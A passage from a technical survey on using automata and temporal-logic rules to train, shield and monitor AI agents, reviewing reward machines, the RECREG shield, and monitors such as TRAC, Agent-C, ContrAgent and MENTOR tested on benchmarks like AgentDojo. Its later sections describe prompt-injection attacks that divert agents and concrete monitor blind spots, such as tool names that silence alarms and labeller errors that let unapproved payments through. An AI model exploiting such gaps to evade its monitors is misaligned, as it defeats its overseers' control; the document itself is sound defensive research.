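These results assume a finite-state system. For systems that need a stack themselves, such as agents that start sub-agents to any depth, Pommellet and Touili showed that even HyperLTL is undecidable, and that two "there exists" quantifiers are enough to make it so. Kuske and colleagues point to one way to avoid this problem by comparing only runs with the same pattern of calls and returns.

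Without a model of the agent, testers can only compare runs they have observed. Two runs are enough to show that an agent violates the strict requirement that the same public inputs always produce the same public outputs. But a language model that picks its words at random will usually violate this requirement even if it leaks nothing. Generalised noninterference allows random answers, but no finite number of observed runs can show a violation, because the third run it requires may not have occurred yet.

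## Experiments: training agents with automata as specifications

An enforcer intervenes while an agent is working. Designers can also use an automaton during training, either to reward the agent for following a specification or to keep it from breaking rules while it experiments.

### What step-by-step rewards cannot express

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward after each action and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward in total. The standard total, the return, gives later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

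return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step, as in a Markov decision process.

Suppose the office assistant takes exactly two actions, each a *read* or a *send*, and neither changes the state of its environment. The company wants *read send* to earn a lower return than *read read*, *send send* and *send read*. Let r be the reward for reading and s the reward for sending.

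- *Read send* earns less than *read read* only if r + γs < r + γr, and therefore s < r.
- *Read send* earns less than *send send* only if r + γs < s + γs, and therefore r < s.

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so no Markov reward can express the company's ordering.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that such gaps exist for three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies, and as an ordering of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). In one example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if "always left" and "always up" both earn the highest possible return, so does a policy that goes left on some squares and up on others. No Markov reward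 can therefore single out the four acceptable policies.

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a task in a finite environment has a suitable Markov reward, and constructs one if it does. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the problem also arises outside contrived cases.

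These limits apply to a fixed description of the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) mentions a simple way to construct states that resolves one of the counterexamples. In the office, the state would only need to record whether the assistant has read a file.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, put the missing memory into a finite automaton that hands out the rewards. After every step, a labeller reports which relevant events have just occurred, and the automaton changes state and outputs a reward. In their example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

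| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee (start) | The agent reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | It steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | It reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | It steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

The agent sees the machine's state as well as its own position. It needs both because, from the same square, it should go to the coffee if it has none and to the office if it has some. The reward is Markov again when the state includes both the environment's state and the machine's, so ordinary learning algorithms work. Brafman and colleagues used the same construction for rewards that depend on history.

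A machine with two states solves the assistant's problem. It gives a reward of −1 for a *send* after a *read* and 0 for everything else, so *read send* earns −γ and the other three sequences earn 0. The task of always moving in the same direction takes six states: one for the start, one for each direction and one for failure.

A reward machine can also make stopping halfway worse than never starting. For McIlraith's robot, the machine could give a reward of −1 when the robot opens the car door and +2 when the person reaches the pavement after all five steps. Without discounting, the robot earns 1 if it finishes, 0 if it never starts and −1 if it leaves the person in the road.

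The machine's structure can also speed up learning. After each real step, the agent can work out what reward it would have received in every other machine state and learn from all of these hypothetical experiences.

Since a reward machine has finitely many states, it can distinguish only finitely many regular classes of histories. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that it cannot count the visits to a place. Its rewards are also fixed, so it cannot describe noisy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the model to cover noisy rewards.

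### Tasks that need counters

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, added counters to reward machines. Their first experiment takes place on a grid with a letter on some of the squares. The agent must visit the letters in an order that belongs to the context-free language

AᴺBCDᴺ.

The environment chooses N at random and replaces the A after N visits, so the agent cannot predict how many D's it will need. The automaton adds one to its counter at every A and subtracts one at every D, so the same automaton works for every N.

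Bester and colleagues compared this agent with agents that used ordinary reward machines. Over 40 trials, the agent with the counter needed fewer steps of experience to learn the task. Part of its advantage comes from the setup of the comparison, since the other method had to learn a separate policy with a separate machine for every N.

In the second experiment, the agent must collect a random number of letters from a mail room, make one coffee for each recipient and then deliver everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. The task is context-sensitive because the number of letters determines both the number of coffees and the number of deliveries. The automaton needs two counters and three non-terminal states. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of subtask and counter values, so it grows with the number of letters.

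Most of these experiments use Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future return for every state and action in a table. With counters, the table has separate entries for every combination of counter values that can occur within the maximum length of a run. The table therefore grows with the numbers the agent may have to count, so a short specification does not necessarily make a task quick to learn.

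### Retracing a path with a stack

Varricchione and colleagues gave the reward machine a stack instead of counters. Formally, a pushdown reward machine has two functions:

- The transition function takes the machine's state, the latest symbol and the top stack entry. It returns the next state and a string of entries, possibly empty, to put in place of the top one.
- The reward function takes the same three inputs and returns a number.

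The machine is deterministic, so it can express tasks in deterministic context-free languages. The main test was a maze task in which the agent must find a treasure and return to the exit by the same path.

The designer can let the agent see the whole stack or only its top k entries. In the maze, the top entry is enough, because it determines the next move on the way back. That entry has only five possible values: four directions, or nothing if the stack is empty. A stack of up to ten moves has 1,398,101 possible contents, and a Q-learning agent that sees the whole stack has to learn what to do for each one separately.

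An agent with counters can't use this shortcut because it sees all their values. For mirrored sequences like these, the number of combinations of values grows exponentially with sequence length, by the theorem of Varricchione and colleagues mentioned earlier. The stack also has exponentially many possible contents, but the agent can ignore everything except the top entry.

The experiments used three sizes of maze:

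| What the agent sees | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top entry of the stack | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |
| Whole stack | Learned the task | Did not learn it | Did not learn it |
| Counters | Learned the task | Did not learn it | Did not learn it |
| Counters, with hypothetical experiences | Did not learn it | Did not learn it | Did not learn it |

The agents with counters probably also failed for a practical reason. Their automaton stored the path as a number in base 4 and could only add fixed amounts, so the number of operations per move grew exponentially with the length of the path. Varricchione and colleagues ended runs after a fixed amount of real time, and they suspect many runs in the larger mazes reached this limit before the agent could finish. On a letter task that needs only one count, an agent with a counter and hypothetical experiences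 did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

An agent sometimes needs to see more than the top entry of the stack. In another test, the stack held between one and five paint stains, and the agent had to order the right amount of soap to clean them. Agents did better the more entries they could see, and only the agent that saw the whole stack learned the best policy.

After training with four deliveries per run, some of the agents could also complete runs with eight. These agents used a hierarchical method, in which one policy sets intermediate goals and others carry them out.

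### Memory the agent has to learn

In all the experiments so far, designers supplied the agent's memory. Varricchione and colleagues also compared such an agent with one that had to develop its own. Both had to touch eight balls, numbered 2 to 9, and then recall in reverse order whether each number was even or odd, by touching one of two other balls each time. The first agent saw the top of a stack that recorded the answers. The second had an LSTM, a neural network with an internal memory that it updates at every step. On a 17×17 map, the agent with the stack succeeded almost immediately, while the LSTM agent improved but remained unreliable. On a 20×20 map, only the agent with the stack learned the task.

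This is weak evidence about whether neural networks can learn to use a stack. With four even and four odd numbers, there are only 70 possible sequences to remember, so a finite automaton is enough. The agent also had to learn to steer towards the balls, which may have been the harder part.

LSTMs can learn to reverse a sequence in a simpler setting. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, had agents read ten symbols and repeat them backwards. Agents with an LSTM or a GRU, a similar network, learned the task. Agents with the newer RetNet or Mamba-2 did not, and those with GatedDeltaNet levelled off at 30 to 40% success.

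The designs ranked differently on a task where the agent had to discover and remember an invisible path, and none had the best memory for both tasks. With an extra reward for visiting new places, GatedDeltaNet succeeded in 63% of test runs and RetNet in 56%, compared with 18% for the GRU and 17% for the LSTM.

Ten symbols is again a fixed length, so neither success nor failure shows whether a network has learned a non-regular rule. Testing that requires longer sequences than the network saw in training. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues ran such tests on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. LSTMs handled longer sequences on regular tasks and on tasks that need only counting. On the other context-free and context-sensitive tasks, only networks with an added stack or tape handled them. These were all small networks that learned each task from scratch. A present-day agent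 built on a language model can write files, so it could keep a stack in a file instead of in the network.

### Rewards do not guarantee safety

A reward machine can penalise violations, but an agent may accept the penalty in exchange for a larger reward, and it may break the rule many times before it learns to avoid the penalty. Penalties can also prevent learning. On the invisible path, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 for every step off the path, which did not change the best possible policy. In runs without the extra reward for visiting new places, this penalty reduced the success rate to zero for every network. The agents could find the path only by making mistakes, which the penalty discouraged.

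Goodall and Belardinelli separate safety from reward. Their method, RECREG, starts with a finite automaton that recognises the bad prefixes of a regular safety property. As with reward machines, the agent sees the automaton's state together with the environment's. The method trains two policies. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the backup policy learns only to minimise the probability of ever violating the property. Before each action, a shield does the following:

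1. It takes the action that the task policy proposes.
2. It estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy from then on.
3. If this probability is below a threshold εₜ for the current step t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes an action from the backup policy.

This is a probabilistic version of allowing a payment only if the enforcer could still refund the customer afterwards.

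The guarantee is meant to hold for any task policy, even an adversarial one. According to the theorem, the agent violates the property with probability at most ε if the thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. For example, with ε = 5% and runs of 400 steps, every step could have a threshold of 0.0125%.

These conditions are slightly too weak because they do not count the backup policy's own risk. Suppose ε is 10%, the first threshold is 0.5% and the second is 9.5%. The only action available in the starting state has a 9% risk. The shield rejects it, but the backup policy has to take it anyway. If nothing goes wrong, the shield may then allow a second action with a 9% risk. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.09, or about 17%. The guarantee holds if the thresholds and the backup policy's risk at the start add up to at most ε. Even under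 the original conditions, the risk stays below 2ε.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains its probabilities:

- In the exact mode, it knows how the environment behaves and calculates them, so the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- In the model-based mode, it estimates the environment's behaviour from experience. The guarantee applies, with high probability, only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
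- In the model-free mode, it learns the risk of each action directly, and the proof covers only what happens in the limit of unlimited training.

The last two modes also assume that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps, so an agent in an unfamiliar environment has no guarantee at the beginning, when it knows least.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method in small simulated worlds. The table gives the share of runs without a violation in the last 100 training runs, averaged over ten repetitions:

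| World and rule | States of the automaton | Target | Exact | Model-based | Model-free | Q-learning without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: the buffer never runs empty | 2 | 96% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 0% |
| Slippery bridge: never step into lava | 2 | 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.8% |
| Coloured grid: after a B square, reach an M square and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps | 22 | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 0% |
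| Mini Pacman: never touch the ghost | 2 | 99% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% | 39.6% |

The exact mode met its targets to within statistical error. The results for Mini Pacman, the largest of these worlds with 8,124 states, show how much harder it is to meet a target when the agent has to learn the risks. The model-free mode missed its target by almost ten percentage points and was hardly safer than Q-learning with a penalty for violations, which reached 88.3%. The model-based mode came close to the target, but mostly by giving up on the task. Its average return was 0.06, where collecting the food is worth 1, compared with 0.91 for the model-free mode.

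In most of the tests, the rule only forbids certain states, so history matters little. One exception is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. The automaton for this rule has about 30 states. For this game, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, a learning system that uses a neural network to predict the consequences of actions. Adding the shield to DreamerV3 cut the violation rate to about a seventh and raised the average score from 2,440 to 2,700. In three robot simulations, the shield also made violations much rarer, but the agents earned less reward. The guarantee applies to these versions only if the network's predictions are accurate enough.

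RECREG covers only regular safety properties, and none of the experiments with stacks or counters bounds the probability of a violation. So far, no comparable experiment has tested a learning agent under a context-free safety rule with such a guarantee.

### Where the automata come from

In nearly all these experiments, people designed the automata. For one task, delivering exactly one letter without breaking a decoration, Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT translate an English description into a formal language, then obtained the automaton from the translation. The task was regular, and short enough for a person to check the result easily.

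*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) showed that a program can also learn a reward machine from data, without a list of relevant events. The program looks for a machine that explains why the same step earned different rewards at different times. The rewards must already depend on the history in the right way, so the method can uncover the structure of an existing reward but cannot determine which runs a company should consider safe.

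The symbols are also much easier to obtain in these worlds than from an agent's log. On a grid, the labeller can read from the simulator whether the agent is standing on a decoration or in lava. For an agent that writes emails and runs its own scripts, the labeller has to work out from text and code what the agent did, and the environment has too many states to list in a table.

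## Experiments: monitoring language-model agents with temporal rules

Most of the systems that researchers have tested for monitoring language-model agents share one design:

1. A labeller turns the latest text or tool call into symbols. For example, it reads "Fine, go ahead and pay Miller" in the manager's email and records *approve*.
2. A monitor updates its state and checks the rules.
3. If a proposed tool call would break a rule, the system blocks the call or makes the language model generate a different one.

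A simpler alternative is to give a second language model the rules and the log and ask it which rules the agent has broken. This judge needs no formulas or labeller.

### Judges against monitors

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from language-model agents in three simulated worlds. The agents had been given the rules but sometimes broke them. The researchers' monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), uses a language model only as the labeller and checks LTL formulas by progression.

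| World | Task | Number of rules | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages with one truck | 27 | Load package 1 at most once |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | 4 | Take the knife only to cut something within the next four steps |
| ScienceWorld | Measure a temperature | 5 | After opening a door, go through it at the next step |

Some judges received only the rules and the log. A second group also received examples of obeyed and broken rules, and a third received all of this plus the correct labels for every step. The same models served as judges and labellers. They ranged from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all are now outdated.

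Alamdari and colleagues measured accuracy over 40 runs with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that are reported. TRAC consistently scored highest, and it beat the largest judges even when a small model did its labelling. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they had more trouble relating events to each other than recognising them.

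The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. A judge could lose points by reading an English rule differently from the formula. This version of TRAC also restarts a formula after each violation. If an agent loads package 1 three times, TRAC reports the second load but treats the third as a first load. A judge that also reports the third load, as its instructions imply, is marked as raising a false alarm.

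A set of controlled tests does not have this problem. Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs of unrelated events, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer, and asked the judges whether each log satisfied a rule. Half of the logs did. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which requires A and, at some later step, B. The complex rule allowed 16 sequences of events.

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
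|---|---|---|
| Distance between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to chance, while frontier models stayed accurate | Frontier models also lost accuracy, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models lost accuracy | Frontier models also lost accuracy |
| Number of objects described at each step | Smaller models lost accuracy, while frontier models did not | Frontier models also lost accuracy |

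Neither more precise wording nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably helped. However, the judges had to read the logs unaided. A model that can run code could check logs this uniform with a short script, which would amount to writing its own monitor.

### Predicting violations

An extended version of TRAC tries to prevent violations. At each step, it samples several ways in which the agent might continue over the next three steps and calculates how many of them break a rule. If the share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

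- It generates five possible actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt, based on what remains of the formula.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested each method in 40 runs per world, on simpler tasks than before. For every combination of model and world, at least one method reduced violations, and none significantly reduced the agents' rewards. But a company would have to test which method works for its own agent. The agent can still break a rule under all three methods, and the sampling takes extra computation at every step.

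ProbGuard (Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and others, 2025) also intervenes when the estimated risk reaches a threshold. It estimates the risk from a learned model of the agent rather than by sampling the agent itself, so it may miss risks in situations that the model represents badly.

### Enforcing rules on tool calls

Other systems check every proposed tool call and refuse those that break a rule. In AgentSpec (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Jun Sun, a rule has a trigger, one or more checks and a response. For example, a rule could trigger on a *pay* call, check whether the log contains an approval, and block the payment if it doesn't. Later studies use AgentSpec as a baseline.

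Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the language model is still writing a tool call. A solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules after the proposed call. If not, Agent-C discards the call's text and has the model write another call. It can return open-weight models to a particular point in the text, but commercial models have to start the call again.

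Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The baselines included DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an agent follows a written policy.

| Measure | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the rules, average for open-weight models | 37.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 100% |
| Compliance with the rules, average for commercial models | 80.6% | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |
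| Shop tasks that Qwen3-32B completed without breaking a rule | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |

The share of tasks completed in compliance rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. In extra tasks where a malicious customer asked for something forbidden, Agent-C prevented all harm. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in more than 20% of these shop tasks.

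Kamath and colleagues' theorem predicts this perfect compliance, since Agent-C allows a call only if the run can still satisfy the formulas afterward. However, the theorem covers a whole run only if it ends normally. If the agent stops before making a required call, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

Xiao and colleagues write rules as contracts, which pair a guarantee by the agent with an assumption about its environment. For example, the agent guarantees to keep refunds within the authorised limit, assuming that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations. When something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the agent broke its guarantee or the assumption failed.

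They tested their system, ContrAgent, on SOPBench, which contains customer-service procedures from seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. A procedure permits some of the requested tasks and forbids others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per field:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
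| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Prompting worked worst for long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. It also depended on the model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. But the weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under the contracts. (Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.)

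### Telling the agent what to do next

Blocking a call does not help an agent complete its task if the agent cannot find an alternative. In one test by Anand and colleagues, a customer asked for a business-class flight that the travel rules did not allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in 5 runs the agent booked no flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because it wrongly required the agent to ask the customer for confirmation first.

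MENTOR therefore also suggests a permitted call when it blocks one. It turns the LTL rules into a game between the agent, which chooses the calls, and the environment, which chooses their results. From this game, it works out which calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and which bring the agent closer to fulfilling its remaining obligations. For open-weight models, it can also change the next-token probabilities so that the model writes fewer forbidden calls.

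Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted how often all five runs succeeded. For two small commercial models, the results on the benchmark MANTRA were:

| Field | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
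| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR usually did better than AgentSpec. In Operations, it raised Llama 3.1's average success rate from 26% to 61%, while AgentSpec raised it to 34%. Qwen3.6, however, did slightly better with AgentSpec (84%) than with MENTOR (79%). Each field has only 43 to 57 tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

MENTOR also blocks an agent from ending its run while an obligation is open. On MANTRA, it stopped doing this after 25 calls. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished obligations at the end of the run and records a violation if the agent still does not act. Like the enforcers in the theory, these systems can block calls but can't make an agent finish its work.

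### Which language classes the systems can express

The systems differ in the rules they can state:

| System | Conditions on the order of actions | Conditions on data and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| TRAC | Regular, as far as LTL can express them | Only what the labeller turns into symbols |
| AgentSpec | Depends on the program code in the checks, which can read earlier calls | Depends on the code |
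| Agent-C | Regular, but only comparisons between pairs of calls | Arguments, outputs and the state of the tools |
| ContrAgent | Regular, as far as LTLf can express them | Arguments, stored values, and counts or totals compared with a constant |
| MENTOR | Regular, as far as LTLf can express them | Arguments, counts and lists of earlier values |
| ProbGuard | Regular, if the learned model has finitely many states | Only what the model's states record |

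Agent-C's rules are combinations of statements such as "every *pay* has an earlier *approve*" and "some *ask* comes before some *pay*". They cannot express the rule that every payment needs a new approval. The traces

approve pay approve pay

approve pay pay approve pay

agree on all statements of this kind, but only the upper one obeys the rule. A developer can get around this by making the payment tool report whether there is an unused approval.

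Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring three calls to occur in a fixed order by checking the order of each pair. This is not enough unless the calls' arguments link them. If the required order is *ask*, *approve*, *pay*, the trace *approve ask pay approve* passes all three pairwise checks, although the manager approved nothing between the request and the payment.

ContrAgent can limit the number of payments to five, which is a regular condition. It cannot require that payments never outnumber approvals, because its contracts compare counts only with constants. MENTOR's language can express this rule by attaching a constraint to each payment:

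count(*pay*) < count(*approve*)

It can even express the rule that an agent must follow an approved plan in order, which is not context-free. The constraint would require the next command to equal the plan entry whose position, counting from zero, is the number of commands already run. Anand and colleagues' worked examples use neither possibility and need only regular conditions and data.

The truck-loading experiment in Alamdari and colleagues' study comes closest to needing a stack. An agent may load or unload an area of the truck only if all the areas nearer the door are free. It must therefore unload packages in the reverse order of loading, like the assistant giving up its permissions. This rule would not be regular for a truck of unlimited length. But the truck has only four areas, and the labels show which ones are free, so the formula can, for example, forbid unloading the second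 area while the first is occupied, which requires no memory.

In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns a context-free grammar for a database query language, which then restricts the text a language model can write as a query. The agent's own actions are restricted by formulas of LTL with data, not by the grammar. One formula forbids evaluating the same grammar twice unless the training examples have changed in between. These rules, together with a time limit, made the agent 3.8 times faster. The learned grammars remained almost as good at rejecting invalid queries, but for one of the three query languages, the share of valid queries they accepted fell from 56% to 18%.

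So none of these experiments needed more than regular conditions and data. This is only weak evidence about agents in general, because most of the rules came from customer-service procedures or small simulated worlds. Researchers also could test only rules that their system could state. For one benchmark, for example, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 rules that a monitor could check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls, and left out rules that depended on facts in a database.

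### When the labeller is wrong

Alamdari and colleagues proved that every violation TRAC reports is real if the labeller is perfect, but the labellers in their experiments made mistakes. In ScienceWorld, the labellers got 98 to 99% of the labels right, and in TextWorld all but the smallest model did equally well. In the truck world, accuracy was only 77 to 79%.

A labeller with high accuracy can still be too unreliable for long runs. If a verdict depends on 100 labels, each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The effect of an error depends on the rule. Under the payment rule, the monitor blocks a legitimate payment if the labeller misses an approval, and lets an unapproved payment through if the labeller reports an approval that never happened.

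In the truck world, Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, so a larger model would probably not have solved the problem. The labels may have been inaccurate because the prompt covered a single action, while whether an area of the truck is free depends on earlier actions. If so, taking the memory out of the formula only shifted the task of tracking earlier actions to the labeller.

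An agent can do worse with a monitor that relies on a bad labeller than with no monitor at all. Anand and colleagues tried several labellers for MENTOR in the Sneaky Sasquatch field and counted the tasks in which an agent succeeded in all three runs. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, both agents they tested succeeded on about 80% of tasks. With open-weight labellers that had no special training, they succeeded on between 2% and 9%. Without MENTOR, the same agents succeeded on 33% and 23% of tasks under a stricter test, which required success in all five runs. With a small open-weight labeller trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the agents succeeded on between 60% and 68% of tasks in the three-run test. In the shop, the choice of labeller made little difference.

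ContrAgent avoids most of this problem by using fixed tests instead of a language model, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. These labels are reliable, but they cover only what is visible in the structure of a call, so ContrAgent cannot detect whether a polite reply to a customer reveals a secret. Xiao and colleagues measured how much labelling errors affected detection in 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench. Correcting the most important label raised the share of detected runs only from 75.1% to 75.4%, because the contracts did not cover the remaining runs.

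### Where the rules come from

Companies usually write their rules in manuals for human employees, so the rules have to be translated into formulas. MENTOR uses three copies of a language model to do this. One translates the manual, another writes test traces and labels each as permitted or forbidden, and a third settles disagreements. A program compares the formulas' results with the labels, and the models revise their work until the two match or they reach a limit on the number of attempts.

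Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. In their main experiments, Claude Opus 5 filled all three roles, so it could make the same mistake in the formula and in the test traces. The choice of translator also matters. In Operations, Llama 3.1 succeeded in all three runs on 38% of the tasks when Claude Opus 5 translated the rules, but on only 9% when the smaller Claude Sonnet did.

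In ContrAgent, a language model fills in templates from a fixed vocabulary. The system then translates each formula back into English for a person to review, and checks whether the contracts contradict each other. The contradiction check cannot detect a missing rule.

Mistakes in the rules can also distort the benchmarks. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, a different benchmark from SOPBench, did not check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient registration tasks, the agent had to look up details such as the patient's insurance status and enter them. In 68% of Qwen3's runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent had entered at least one detail that did not match what it had looked up.

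A manual may also leave out dangers that its authors considered obvious. Hazard analysis starts from the harm instead. In one widely used method, Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis, engineers list the losses they want to prevent and then consider four ways in which each action could contribute to them. For agents, all four lead to rules about sequences:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example | Rule |
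|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it when it is needed | The agent uses a secret key and leaves it in the code | G(*use key* → F *remove key*) |
| The agent takes it when it causes harm | The assistant sends a message after reading a confidential file | G(*read* → ¬F *send*) |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent erases the old disk before testing the new one | ¬*erase* W *test* |
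| The agent stops it too soon or continues it too long | The robot leaves the person standing in the road | The run contains either no steps or all five |

These rules are regular, but they also depend on the labeller recognising the right events. In the disk example, it must record *test* only when the new disk has passed the test. If it records *test* whenever the agent starts a test, the agent can obey the formula and still lose the data.

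## Recorded agent runs: how well written rules separate harmful from ordinary behaviour

The monitors in the previous section checked live agents, mostly against rules written for particular procedures. Kekatos and colleagues instead tested a few general rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. They replayed the logs through a monitor and compared its verdicts with the logs' existing labels.

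### Five general rules

Each rule requires an approval at some point before a risky action. For deletions, it is

G(*delete* → ONCE *approve*)

The other four rules have the same form. The labeller recognises the kind of action by words in the tool's name:

| Kind of action | Examples of words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying something | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | disable, deactivate, bypass |
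| Paying | transfer, payment, purchase |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| Changing a device or setting | activate, reboot, configure |

The labeller counts a tool as an approval if its name contains a word such as "confirm" or "authorize". This test is crude, because a tool's name does not show whether a person approved anything. In one harmful run, the agent called *search_db*, *read*, *confirm_for_deletion* and *delete*, and the third name kept the monitor from raising an alarm. An early version of the labeller also looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and so counted *invite_user_to_slack*, a tool for the messaging service Slack, as an approval. Each call to it stopped the rules from raising alarms for the rest of the run. Correcting the mistake raised the share of successful attacks detected in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

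### Results on attacks and harmless runs

Most of the logs came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The tasks involve office work, Slack, travel or banking. In an attacked run, something the agent reads, such as an email, contains a planted instruction. A program then checks the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether the attacker succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues focused on runs by GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

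They also used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one. They counted only alarms at the last step for STAC, but alarms anywhere in the run for AgentDojo. The figure for failed attacks follows from their published counts.

| Runs | Number | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,931 | 70.1% |
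| Failed AgentDojo attacks | 4,749 | 19.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 123 | 29.3% |

MonPoly, its formally verified version and an independently developed monitor all flagged the same 347 STAC attacks, so the result does not depend on which of the three is used. The 70.1% detection rate for AgentDojo may overstate how well the rules recognise attacks, because an alarm counts as a detection even if the user's own request triggered it. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker makes it do something else as well, an alarm about the bill counts.

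An enforcer using these rules would interrupt almost three in ten harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a human should review, but not for blocking actions. Replaying recorded runs also cannot show what an agent would do after being blocked, such as whether it would ask for the missing approval.

The rates describe how the rules classify these old runs, not how often current agents cause harm. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page from a UK government collection of AI tests, reports that one type of attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o but only 7.3% against a model from February 2025. *INFUSE* (2026) found that planted instructions still diverted newer models, GPT-5 in 26.3% of attacked runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%.

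### Approval rules without approvals

The rules raise so many false alarms because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals. If *approve* never occurs, "no payment before an approval" permits the same runs as "no payment". A guard that checks each tool name on its own, without looking at the history, would therefore flag the same runs.

The rules' detection and false alarm rates both depend on how often a task involves risky actions. In banking, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks, but also 19 of 24 harmless runs. In travel, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 3 of 27 harmless runs.

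If the monitor counted a user's request to pay a bill as approval, that approval would have to specify which payment it covers. The attacked runs begin with the same kinds of request, so a monitor that treated such a request as general approval would also let the attacker's payment through.

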